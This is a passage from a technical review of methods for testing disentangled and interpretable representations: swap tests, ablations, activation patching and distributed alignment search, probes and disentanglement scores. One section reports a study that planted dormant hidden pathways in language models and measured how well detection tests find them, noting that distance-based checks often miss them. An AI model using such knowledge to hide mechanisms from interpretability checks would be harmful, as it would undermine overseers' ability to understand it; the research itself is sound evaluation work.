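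They measured this change in the code, and then again after a probe converted the code into the block's movement in pixels. The models don't produce images, so the probe takes the decoder's place. The control model was trained on the same data but without the penalty.

| Weight of the penalty | Change in the code | Change in the block's predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.02 | 12.6 pixels |
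| 0.25 | 0.96 | 13.8 pixels |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 13.7 pixels |
| 2 (one training run) | 0.52 | 13.7 pixels |

The heaviest penalty halved the pattern's influence on the code without reducing its influence on the predicted movement, which stayed slightly above the control's.

A code with two units shows how this can happen. Suppose the readout is 10 times the first unit and ignores the second, and that a change in the nuisance factor moves the units by 0.1 and 1. Removing the second unit's movement shrinks the change in the code by about 90%, but the readout still moves by 1. The size of a change in the code is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which directions the decoder uses. Resani and Shi found something similar in a separate robot simulation. Two directions in a code of 192 numbers accounted for about 99.8% of the error in the decoded physical quantities, and a version of the penalty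 increased the unwanted variation in those two directions.

### Three checks from causal models

Monteiro and colleagues propose a set of checks for models that change one property of an image, such as turning a red 3 into a red 8. They write the edit as f(x, p, p*), where x is the image, p its current factor values and p* the desired ones. In any causal model, three properties hold:

- **Composition:** changing nothing gives back the same image, so f(x, p, p) = x.
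- **Effectiveness:** the output has the requested values, so a perfect judge would read p* from f(x, p, p*).
- **Reversibility:** changing a factor and then changing it back restores the image, so f(f(x, p, p*), p*, p) = x. This requires that the original process can be inverted.

In a swap test, composition means plain reconstruction, effectiveness means preservation and transfer, and reversibility means the double swap. The table shows results on MNIST digits with independent colours. Composition and reversibility are measured as distances from the original image, so lower is better.

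| Model | Composition | Digit correct after a requested change | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the input unchanged | 0.00 | 10.5% | 0.00 |
| Variational autoencoder, encoder removed | 19.04 | 97.1% | 19.04 |
| Variational autoencoder, β = 1 | 5.98 | 98.7% | 7.67 |
| Variational autoencoder, β = 2 | 6.86 | 99.5% | 9.10 |
| Adversarially trained generator | 4.92 | 94.3% | 9.22 |

The first two rows are deliberately useless models. One returns its input unchanged, which gives it perfect composition and reversibility. For this reason, *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) warns that the three scores can't show which model is best unless one model wins on all of them. The other has no encoder and draws a random digit of the requested class and colour. It easily passes the effectiveness test but scores poorly on composition because it keeps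 nothing else from the original.

Repeating a check makes it stricter. After ten rounds of requesting no change, the distance between the first variational autoencoder's output and the original had grown from 5.98 to 17.36, close to the 19.04 of the model with no encoder. Each round lost a little of the original digit until the output was almost a random digit. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests another strict check, which compares changing several factors one after another with changing them all at once.

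A model can pass all three checks without having separated the factors. Toy code D, which stores t × n in the nuisance block, passes if the experimenter can measure only t. Changing t gives the requested t, changing it back restores the input, and requesting no change leaves the input unchanged. But changing t also reverses n. Only a judge for n can detect this, so the checks are least reliable for nuisance factors that nobody has labelled.

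### Remedies and their costs

An invertible network, such as the classifier of Jacobsen and colleagues, has no reconstruction error unless the inversion fails numerically, but its code has to be as large as the image.

A stronger decoder makes small factors visible if the code holds them. Klein and colleagues suggest combining their approach with a VQ-VAE, whose discrete code can give sharper reconstructions. But a stronger decoder can also supply more of the image by itself, so it may depend less on the part of the code under test. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) explains that a model can fit its training images well while ignoring the factor values it is given, and that a larger β discourages this. However, a β large enough to make a model follow the requested factors can also erase faint ones.

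Some strong generators also make the baseline harder to define. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) edits images with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step, and strengthens the requested factors during sampling. The paper doesn't report composition, because the measure is ill-defined for this kind of guided sampling.

A fresh decoder trained on the frozen code, like those of Jaiswal and colleagues, can recover a factor that the original decoder didn't reproduce. But a powerful decoder may infer that factor from its correlations with other factors. A useful control is to train the same decoder on codes shuffled among images with the same task factor. If it reproduces the nuisance factor just as accurately from the shuffled codes, it is predicting that factor from the task factor.

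Klein and colleagues avoid the decoder in another way. They cover one patch of the input at a time and record how each unit responds. This can show that a unit is sensitive to a small region that the decoder blurs, but not which property of the region matters. For example, a unit that responds to a stroke could be responding to its thickness or its curvature.

The easiest remedy is to test the judge on plain reconstructions before running any swaps. If it does badly, one can train it further on reconstructions, using the labels of the original images. This teaches it to handle blur, but also to compensate for the decoder's mistakes. If the decoder often turns 8s into 3s with a faint smudge in the middle, the judge will learn to call a smudged 3 an 8. Its score then measures how much information about the digit survives in the pixels rather than whether the decoder drew the right digit, so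 someone still has to check that by looking at the outputs.

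## Swapped and ablated codes that no real input produces

A *natural code* is a code that the encoder produces for some real input. Swaps and ablations create other codes, and a decoder trained only on matched blocks may never have received anything like them. If its output is wrong, the code may mix the factors, or the decoder may be failing because the code is unlike those it was trained on. A correct output is ambiguous too, because an unnatural code can produce the expected answer through a computation that the network never normally uses.

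### Mixing two natural codes

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that a mixture of two natural codes can be unnatural. Suppose the code has two units and the natural codes fill a disc of radius r centred on zero. The codes (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on the edge. Joining the first unit of one to the second unit of the other gives (r, r), and its distance from the centre is

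√(r² + r²) = √2 × r

The new code is about 41% farther out than any natural code.

They also prove which shapes avoid this problem. Mixtures always stay natural only if the natural codes include every combination of the values that the units take. Repeated swaps can produce any such combination, starting from a natural code with the desired first value and copying in each remaining value from a natural code that has it. If every mixture is natural, the finished combination must be natural too. If the set of natural codes is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its members, it must therefore be a box with sides parallel to the axes, not a disc, an ellipse or a tilted box.

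A swap test exchanges whole blocks, so its requirement is weaker. Every task block must occur with every nuisance block, but the codes within a block can form any shape. The ideal toy code meets this condition, and so does code D, which stores t and t × n. Codes A, B and C don't, because each holds a factor twice and a swap can give the two copies different values. Yet code C passes every swap, while code D fails half of the random ones. A swap can therefore fail when it produces only natural codes and succeed when it produces unnatural ones.

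Mixed codes can be more or less natural, since correlated factors make some of them rare without making them impossible. Mixing codes is less likely to produce an unnatural one in a variational autoencoder, because training makes its units independent and normally distributed across the dataset, though only approximately. If they were exactly so, mixing two random codes would give another code from the same distribution.

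The theorem applies directly to ablations that take the replacement value from another input. A fixed replacement value can be worse. In the ideal toy code, both units are always +1 or −1, so setting one to its mean of 0 always produces an unnatural code.

### Swaps inside networks that have no image decoder

Researchers can also run swap tests inside language models and classifiers, even though these networks don't generate images. They choose a layer and treat the layers up to that point as the encoder, the activity there as the code, and the remaining layers as the decoder. The output is the network's own answer, so the test often needs no separate judge.

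In an *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on a target input and a source input, copies part of the source's activity into the target's, and then runs the remaining layers. A hypothesis such as "this part of the code holds t" predicts how the answer should change. The share of correct predictions is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

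The relevant information may lie along directions that don't match individual units, as in toy code F. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) therefore learns a rotation and makes the exchange in the rotated coordinates:

ĥ = Q⁻¹ [(I − D) Q h_target + D Q h_source]

Here h_target and h_source are the two activity vectors, Q is the rotation, I is the identity matrix, and D is a matrix of zeros and ones that selects the coordinates to exchange. Training adjusts Q to make the predicted answers more likely and leaves the network unchanged. The experimenter then measures accuracy on new pairs.

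In code F, the right Q turns the two units back into t and n. Swapping one of these rotated coordinates always gives a natural code, whereas swapping one of the original units never does when the inputs differ in only one factor. Choosing good directions can therefore avoid both unnatural codes and mixed units.

Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, carried out a close equivalent of a nuisance-block swap in nine language models with 4 to 16 billion parameters. The task factor was a sentence's meaning, and the nuisance factor was its wording. For each of 1,400 sentences, they had 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences with a different meaning. They used half of these to find directions v with a high ratio

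(vᵀ S_meaning v) / (vᵀ S_wording v)

where the two matrices S record how the code moves when the meaning or only the wording changes. Up to 32 of these directions formed the task subspace, and everything else formed the nuisance subspace.

They then swapped one subspace at the last word of the text between a sentence and a donor from the unused half. The table shows how much the model's next-word predictions changed, measured by KL divergence. Each range covers the nine models.

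| Exchanged part | Donor is a paraphrase | Donor has a different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Task subspace | 0.034 to 0.052 | 0.337 to 0.427 |
| Nuisance subspace | 0.118 to 0.149 | 0.109 to 0.138 |

Exchanging the task subspace had the expected effect. Exchanging the nuisance subspace also changed the predictions, and in all nine models the change was slightly smaller when the donor had a different meaning than when it was a paraphrase. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that this subspace still holds some information about meaning. If that were the main cause, donors with a different meaning should have had the larger effect.

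The pattern looks more like a general disturbance, which unnatural codes could cause, but neither explanation fits all the results. A general disturbance should have been at least as large with donors on unrelated topics, yet those donors moved the predictions by only 0.014 to 0.105 in three groups of sentences.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) controlled for such disturbances in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*. They asked Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google DeepMind, to rate its confidence in answers it had given, and copied the model's activity just after the answer from one question to another. When the donor question had a different confidence level, the reported confidence moved towards the donor's. This shift was larger than the disruption caused by copying alone, which they measured using donors with the same confidence level.

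Kumaran and colleagues also found that their interventions moved the activity no farther than it normally varies between questions. Their swap had an advantage because it exchanged the entire vector at one position. A real input had produced that vector, so only its combination with the rest of the text was new.

### Harmless and harmful departures

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common methods move a language model's activity away from its natural values:

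- adding the average difference between two conditions
- replacing the activity with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction
- exchanging a subspace found by DAS

The researchers measured how far each method moved the activity from natural activity using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud must travel to match another. They subtracted the distance between comparable sets of natural vectors as a baseline, and all three methods exceeded it. With a sparse autoencoder, the reconstruction is already slightly unnatural before any unit is ablated.

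Moving a code away from those that real inputs produce is harmless to many claims if later layers ignore the direction of the move. It can also be harmless when later layers use that direction. Suppose a decoder's output depends only on the sign of a unit whose value is usually 1 for thin digits and 3 for thick ones. A swap might combine the value 1 with a thick digit. That combination is unnatural, but the output doesn't change because the sign is still positive.

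Harmful departures activate a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive for natural inputs but affects the output during an intervention. Grant and colleagues construct an example in which a code of four numbers feeds three units. Each unit outputs zero unless its weighted input is high enough, and the network answers A if any unit is active and B otherwise. The intervention adds the average difference between A codes and B codes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B code.

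| Code | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second case: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, first case: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, second case: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first case, after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second case, after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both B codes now give the answer A, but the first does so only through unit 3, which no natural code activates. Someone who looked only at the answers would count both as evidence about how the network normally recognises A.

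Replacing a code with the average for its own class can also change the network's output. In the example, the mean of the two A codes is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which activates none of the units, so the network outputs B.

A hidden pathway can also have an effect only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, C, and an extra input for the context. At one setting of that input, the altered code gives A, as expected. At a higher setting it gives C, although no natural code would give C there. An experimenter who tested only the first setting would miss the effect.

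Whether a departure from the codes that real inputs produce is a problem depends on the claim. An unusual way of reaching the answer may be acceptable to someone who only wants to control that answer, but not to someone who wants to know how the network normally reaches it.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues train DAS to bring each altered code close to the average of natural codes with the intended factor values. In a simulation with ten classes, the earth mover's distance was 0.032 with training on the answers and 0.007 with this method, and accuracy stayed above 99%. They caution that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways.

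### The dispute over subspace illusions

Two years earlier, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had argued that subspace swaps can create what they call an interpretability illusion. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output varies with x through the unit h₃. The unit h₁ also varies with x, but it is *disconnected* because the output does not depend on it. The unit h₂ is *dormant* because it is always zero, though a nonzero value could change the output.

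Suppose the target is x = 1 and the source is x = 5. Swapping h₃ changes the output to 5, as it should. But swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve h₃, also changes the output to 5. This swap turns the hidden code (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The difference in h₁ between the two inputs has moved h₂ away from zero. Swapping h₁ alone or h₂ alone would not change the output.

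Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used sentences that mention two people and then repeat one name as the giver of an object, so the other name is the right continuation. They exchanged one factor, the order of the two names, and a successful swap should make the model give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

They ran DAS on a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and on the *residual stream*, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to. In the feed-forward layer, 3,072 hidden units feed an output of 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected from the output. In the table, a fall of 100% means the model on average no longer prefers the right name.

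| Exchanged part | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Entire feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect without its disconnected part, but the feed-forward direction lost most of its own. In the first row, exchanging the entire feed-forward layer inserted a vector that the network had actually produced, and this slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. The feed-forward direction had a large effect only when it was exchanged separately from the rest of the layer.

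Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, reject the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that natural activity often varies along disconnected directions, so a good direction can have a disconnected part too. They show that even h₃ fails the test in the three-unit network. After they removed h₃'s disconnected part, the swap changed the output from 1 to only 1.8.

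That figure depends on a scaling choice. Removing the disconnected part shortens the direction, and Wu and colleagues don't rescale it. Makelov and colleagues define a swap with a direction of length 1. Rescaling to that length gives an output of 5, so h₃ passes. But the supposedly illusory direction also passes with rescaling, and both fail without it, so the test can't tell the two directions apart in this network.

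Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their example, because rotating the hidden units would exchange the roles of the two directions. They argue that it is not artificial in real networks, where such a rotation would have to combine activity from separate parts of the model.

The two groups also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. Wu and colleagues got similar results, with about 4% of answers switching in the feed-forward layer and 70% in the residual stream. They regard 4% as a failure to find anything. They also object to measuring the fall in preference, because if the probability of the right name dropped from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference would count as having fallen by about half.

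Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component matters if changing it halves the logit difference, even if few answers switch. GPT-2 typically favoured the right name by about 33 to 1, and halving the logit difference would reduce this to about 6 to 1. The effect was therefore much larger than in Wu and colleagues' example, although it rarely changed the answer.

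Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction on each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may not work for any other facts, and the test shows only that the swap can make the network give the source's answer.

The measurements are mostly not in dispute. Wu and colleagues are right that the swap shows this direction can influence the network's answer. But in the three-unit example, the swap changes the answer by giving h₂ a value that no input produces, so Makelov and colleagues' warning still applies to claims about what the network normally does.

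### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

DAS searches only among rotations. According to Grant and colleagues, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map can align any algorithm with any network.

Toy code D shows how an experimenter can mistakenly credit the encoder with separating the factors when a map separated them. A nonlinear map can replace the code's second unit, t × n, with the product of both units, which equals n. If we exchange n in these new coordinates and then reverse the map, every swap passes and every code is natural.

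A perfect score with an unrestricted map is therefore no evidence that the network uses the proposed algorithm. Allowing only rotations and testing on new inputs both make the test more meaningful, but a search over rotations can still try many directions.

### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful swaps used a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) solved this by planting hidden pathways in four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations.

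One task was to choose a verb that agreed with its subject, such as "are" after "The keys near the cabinet". The other was to choose "he" or "she" after a sentence about, for example, a king. Each configuration had 24 planted units in a layer after the intervention. A planted unit became active only if its input exceeded the highest value that any benchmark prompt produced. The planted units were therefore inactive on all the benchmark prompts and did not change the models' decisions on those prompts.

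The planted units affected the answer in one of four ways:

- **Silent:** they wrote directly to the model's output.
- **Hijack:** they drove one existing neuron.
- **Distributed:** they spread the same drive over 64 neurons.
- **In-range:** they drove 128 neurons but never pushed any of them outside its natural range, so only the combination of values was unusual.

Liu and Chen could switch the planted units off and repeat each intervention. If an intervention gave the intended answer only with the units on, they counted it as a wrong-mechanism success.

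They then tested whether various warning signs could distinguish these cases from the genuine successes. The values below are AUROCs. Each is the probability that a random wrong-mechanism success gets a higher warning score than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. Each range covers both tasks and all four models.

| Warning sign | Silent, hijack and distributed pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
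| Distance from the nearest natural code | 0.21 to 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0.39 to 0.94 |
| Projecting later activity, then clamping | 0.82 to 0.99 | 0.48 to 0.90 |

Distance from the natural codes was a poor warning sign that a swap had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. On the pronoun task, it scored below chance for every model and every kind of pathway, at 0.21 to 0.46, because the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural codes than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change tip the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. Keeping only the swaps that stay close to natural codes could therefore make the evidence worse.

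The *clamping test* uses the later layers instead. For each answer, Liu and Chen recorded the range of every later neuron on ordinary prompts that led to that answer. They then repeated the intervention, kept each neuron within its range, and measured how much of the model's preference for its answer disappeared. A large loss means that the decision depended on unusual activity. A departure from ordinary activity that doesn't affect the later layers causes no loss.

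The test worked well for silent, hijack and distributed pathways, but these are the easy cases because they push individual neurons outside their ranges. For silent pathways, clamping is nearly the same as switching off the planted units, which is how Liu and Chen defined the right answer.

In-range pathways are harder, and clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. The last method in the table first moves each layer's activity towards combinations found in similar natural cases, then clamps it. This raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 for both Pythia models and for Qwen on verbs. On pronouns, it reached only 0.48 for Qwen and 0.57 for GPT-2, so Liu and Chen regard the problem as unsolved.

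DAS often found the planted pathways without being directed to them. When DAS was trained on the pronoun task with silent, hijack or distributed pathways present, 81% to 100% of its successes got most of their effect from those pathways. For verbs, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 17% to 76% in the larger models. DAS can therefore achieve good interchange accuracy and still give a mistaken account of how the network works.

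They also prevented DAS from using the main natural directions, including the one it had found in the unmodified model. DAS still succeeded on 8% to 26% of the pronoun examples, mostly through the planted pathways. This reproduces Makelov and colleagues' illusion in a setting where the true cause is known.

A penalty on unusual activity in later layers helped DAS in GPT-2 when DAS could use any direction. On pronouns, the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. When the natural directions were excluded, the penalty reduced the number of false successes, but at least 92% of the remaining ones still relied on planted pathways.

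Planted pathways show what a test can detect but not how often hidden pathways occur naturally, so Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the unmodified models. They flagged a success if clamping removed more than the model's typical preference on an ordinary prompt. For standard interventions, including ordinary DAS, they flagged at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task. They also ran DAS on Pythia-6.9B, excluding only the top main direction and the usual DAS direction, and flagged none of its 2,232 successes.

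Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With one or four of the main directions and the usual DAS direction excluded, Liu and Chen flagged about 30% of DAS successes on verbs and 12% to 14% on pronouns. These cases involved normally active neurons outside their usual ranges, not normally silent neurons. Liu and Chen call the cases candidates because later layers may also have reacted to the clamping itself.

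The low rates elsewhere are evidence only against pathways that the test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes that used the three easier kinds of pathway, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. The test also covered only feed-forward neurons at the final position in the text, so it could have missed a hidden route through attention.

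## How the two tests compare with probes and disentanglement scores

Swaps and ablations can put a network into states that no real input produces. Probes and disentanglement scores avoid this because they use only codes computed from real inputs, and they don't need a decoder. But they measure what information could be extracted from the code, not what the model's own decoder or predictor uses.

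### Equally accurate probes that track different things

A probe's accuracy on new inputs shows how well its output predicts a factor, but not what else changes that output. Ayal Klein's *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) gives a simple example. Two factors, t and n, are each either 0 or 1, and α is a number strictly between 0 and 1. One probe outputs t and another outputs t + αn. The second probe's output is at least 1 when t = 1 and at most α, which is less than 1, when t = 0. Both probes therefore rank every input with t = 1 above every input with t = 0, so both have a perfect AUROC for t. But changing n alone changes the second probe's output by α and leaves the first probe's output the same.

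The same flaw in a judge could distort the results of a swap test. Suppose α is 0.83 and the judge answers t = 1 whenever its output is above 0.9. It makes no mistakes on clean images. If blur lowers every output by 0.2, the judge is still right when t = 1 and n = 1 (an output of 1.63) but wrong when t = 1 and n = 0 (an output of 0.8).

Klein trained linear probes on the hidden states of two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In one setting, the probes had to tell good service from bad in restaurant reviews, and the nuisance factor was the reviewer's opinion of the food. The two opinions agreed in 90% of the training reviews. Klein then tested the probes on reviews that people had rewritten to reverse only the opinion of the food. The table gives the change in a probe's output as a share of the gap between the two classes. For the probe t + αn, this share would be α. Each range covers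 the probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best.

| Task factor | Nuisance factor | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service in restaurant reviews | Opinion of the food | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse in biographies | Gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Sentiment of product reviews | First-person wording | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |
| Sentiment of product reviews | Negation | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |

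For some of the restaurant probes, rewriting the comments about the food moved the service score most of the way to the other class. Klein kept only the 41% of food rewrites that two AI judges accepted as changing the food opinion and nothing else important. Among Qwen probes with nearly the best AUROC, the service score's response was 0.46 to 0.89 on the accepted rewrites and 0.61 to 1.15 on all the food rewrites.

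The main cause was the probes' training data. Negation is twice as common in negative product reviews as in positive ones, while first-person wording is about equally common in both. Yet when Klein made each nuisance factor agree with sentiment in 90% of the training reviews, the probes picked up first-person wording at least as much as negation. Training on data without the correlation mostly removed the effect, though some Qwen restaurant probes still had responses of up to 0.28.

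A researcher can find better probes without rewriting any text. Klein selected the probe that did best on reviews where the two factors disagreed, instead of the one with the highest overall AUROC. This lowered the average response to food on Qwen from 0.69 to 0.54 and lowered AUROC by 0.012. Including probes trained after removing the nuisance directions lowered the average response to 0.34.

### Scores for a whole code

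Disentanglement scores summarise how the factors are arranged among the units. Three are common:

- The *mutual information gap* (MIG) takes the unit that carries the most information about a factor and subtracts the information in the second-best unit. It expresses the gap as a share of the factor's total information and averages over factors.
- *DCI* trains probes to predict every factor from all the units and records how important each unit is to each prediction. *Disentanglement* is high if each unit matters for only one factor, *completeness* is high if each factor depends on only one unit, and *informativeness* is the accuracy of the probes.
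- The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) pairs each factor with a different unit so that the correlations are as strong as possible, and averages them.

The table shows these scores for the toy codes, assuming that DCI's probes give equal credit to equally useful units. Informativeness is scaled so that chance is 0.

| Code | Units | MIG | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness | MCC |
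|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | t, n | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C and E | t, t, n | 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 | 1 | 1 |
| D, linear probe | t, t × n | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D, probe that can multiply | t, t × n | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| F | (t + n)/√2, (t − n)/√2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |

Codes A, C and E have the same three units and differ only in their decoders. Any score computed from the code alone is therefore the same for all three, even though they behave very differently in swaps and ablations.

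Code D gets perfect disentanglement and completeness scores with a linear probe, because the probe can't predict n at all. No unit is then important for n, so n drops out of both averages. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, prove more generally that when an encoder keeps some independent factors perfectly and drops the rest, disentanglement and completeness both approach 1 as the sample grows, and only informativeness falls.

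To test the scores, Joshi and colleagues defined encoders with formulas instead of training them, so they always knew the right answer. They say in their summary that disentanglement was still perfect after an encoder had lost nine of ten factors, but in their account of the same simulation they describe a steady decline. Both are possible, since a probe fitted to limited data can by chance assign some importance to a missing factor. MCC stayed at 1.0 even with one factor left, because it averages only over matched pairs.

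MCC can also mistake correlation between factors for recovery of them. Suppose two factors z₁ and z₂ have correlation ρ, and the two units are z₁ + εz₂ and εz₁ + z₂. Each unit's correlation with its matched factor is then

(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

With ε = 0.5, this is 0.89 if the factors are independent and 0.99 if ρ = 0.9, although the encoder mixes them in the same way in both cases. In the simulations, mixed codes reached an MCC of up to 0.97. DCI's disentanglement score, by contrast, fell so close to zero for mixed codes that they are hard to distinguish from codes that contain no information about the factors.

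Small samples can also inflate MCC. With half as many units as examples, pure noise scored 0.83 because some units matched the factors by luck. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the score of a random code of the same size. In their survey, 25 of 62 recent papers on recovering latent factors relied on MCC.

Mahon, Sha and Lukasiewicz (2024), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, point out that MIG can miss information spread over several units. Suppose one unit holds a factor t and two others hold values whose product is t. Neither of those two predicts t by itself, so MIG doesn't detect the second copy, but the paper's *neuron knockout* score does. To compute it, they match each factor to its own unit, train a new classifier on all the other units, and measure how much accuracy falls compared with a classifier that uses the whole code.

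On images of 3D shapes, a classifier trained on all the units of a β-VAE averaged 99.8% accuracy across the factors. Removing the unit matched to each factor, a test called neuron knockout, lowered accuracy by only 8.0 points. The matched unit alone scored just 19.9% after adjustment for chance, so most of the information was spread across the units. Neuron knockout differs from ablation because it trains a new classifier after removing the unit.

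Mahon and colleagues also tested which scores predict how well a new classifier recognises combinations of shape and size missing from the training data. This resembles a swap test on held-out combinations but leaves out the decoder. The classifier's accuracy was often no better than chance. Across three datasets, accuracy correlated at 0.85 with the single-unit score, 0.72 with knockout, 0.57 with MIG and 0.49 with DCI. The correlations differed less on the 3D shapes, the only dataset where the models did much better than chance.

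### What good predictions leave open

It is tempting to infer from accurate predictions that a network's code is clean. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, works out when such an inference is valid. Let h be the encoder and c the predictor, so the network's prediction for x is c(h(x)). We can append any other quantity q(x) to the code and have the predictor ignore it:

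new code = (h(x), q(x))

new predictor(u, v) = c(u)

Every prediction stays exactly the same, even if q(x) is the lighting in a photograph or the whole photograph.

A *fiber* is the set of all encoder and predictor pairs that make the same predictions. Those predictions determine a property of the code only if the property is the same for every pair in the fiber. They therefore can't show that the code is free of nuisance information unless something rules out pairs whose code carries an extra quantity that the predictor ignores.

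Sevetlidis showed this with classifiers for OfficeHome and PACS, two image collections with the same kinds of objects in several visual domains, such as photographs and drawings. Appending the domain label to the code raised a probe's accuracy at naming the domain from 66.7% to 100% on OfficeHome and from 94.9% to 100% on PACS. The class predictions didn't change, as the construction guarantees. The 94.9% is perhaps more interesting, because the probe could already name the domain almost every time from the original code.

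Ablating the appended label would have no effect on the predictions, even though the label is in the code.

Assumptions about the network can restore the inference from predictions to code. If the predictor gives a different output for every code, then predictions that don't change with lighting imply a code that doesn't either. Further measurements, such as a swap test, can also narrow the possibilities. But different codes can also give the same swap test result, as the ideal code and code C do.

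Sevetlidis also compared five ways of training a classifier to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, with the background as the nuisance factor. Average accuracy was similar, at 87.7% to 89.0%, while a probe for the background scored between 82.1% and 89.3%. The method with the lowest probe score was right 55.2% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background, compared with 63.1% for one of the methods with the highest. These results varied by about 8 to 12 points between runs, so they don't establish a ranking, but there was no sign that making the background harder for a probe to detect made the predictions more robust to it.

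### Where scores and interventions disagree

Roy and colleagues compared causal effect strength, their measure of how much the decoded pixels change when one unit moves, with DCI's disentanglement score. Models with stronger effects tended to have lower disentanglement scores on dSprites (correlation −0.95) and 3DShapes (−0.98). The correlation was positive on CelebA (0.18) and SmallNORB (0.49), but not statistically significant.

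These correlations are based on very few models. The dSprites correlation uses five and depends mostly on the β-VAE, which has an effect strength of 5.0, compared with 7.7 to 8.2 for the others. Without the β-VAE, the published averages give a correlation of −0.42. The 3DShapes correlation matches a calculation with four models. Including the fifth, which had a numerical failure in one of its three runs, gives −0.92.

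Roy and colleagues think the β-VAE's heavier penalty explains the relation. The penalty turns some units into noise, which lowers the average effect, and pushes each remaining unit to specialise in one factor, which raises disentanglement. This explanation is plausible for the β-VAE. Across all the datasets combined, the correlation was positive (0.53), which they attribute to differences between the datasets, such as the larger pixel changes in colour images.

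Effect strength and the disentanglement score need not agree. If a decoder doubles the contrast of its images, effect strength quadruples, but the code and its disentanglement score stay the same.

A model's task performance also does not always match how well it separates factors. In *Measuring the Biases and Effectiveness of Content-Style Disentanglement*, Liu, Thermos and colleagues (2021) took models that divide an image into content and style and removed or replaced their design constraints one at a time. They measured each model's task performance and the correlation between its content and style blocks, where 0 means uncorrelated. The table shows some results for a model that estimates body pose and one that outlines parts of the heart in medical scans.

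| Model | Correlation between blocks | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Pose, original | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Pose, different decoder | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Pose, without its main separation loss | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Heart, original | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Heart, different decoder | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Heart, without constraints on style | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that partial separation often works best. The pose results fit this conclusion, but each change affected more than the separation. In the heart model, the new decoder barely changed the correlation but raised the task score from 0.62 to 0.75, so the decoder's design probably mattered apart from its effect on separation.

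They also warn that two blocks can be uncorrelated because one is empty. To check for this, they train a new decoder on one block and compare its error with that of a decoder that receives no information about the image. A ratio of 1 between the two errors means the block didn't help. The heart model's style block scored about 1.0 in every version, so swapping it would have transferred almost nothing.

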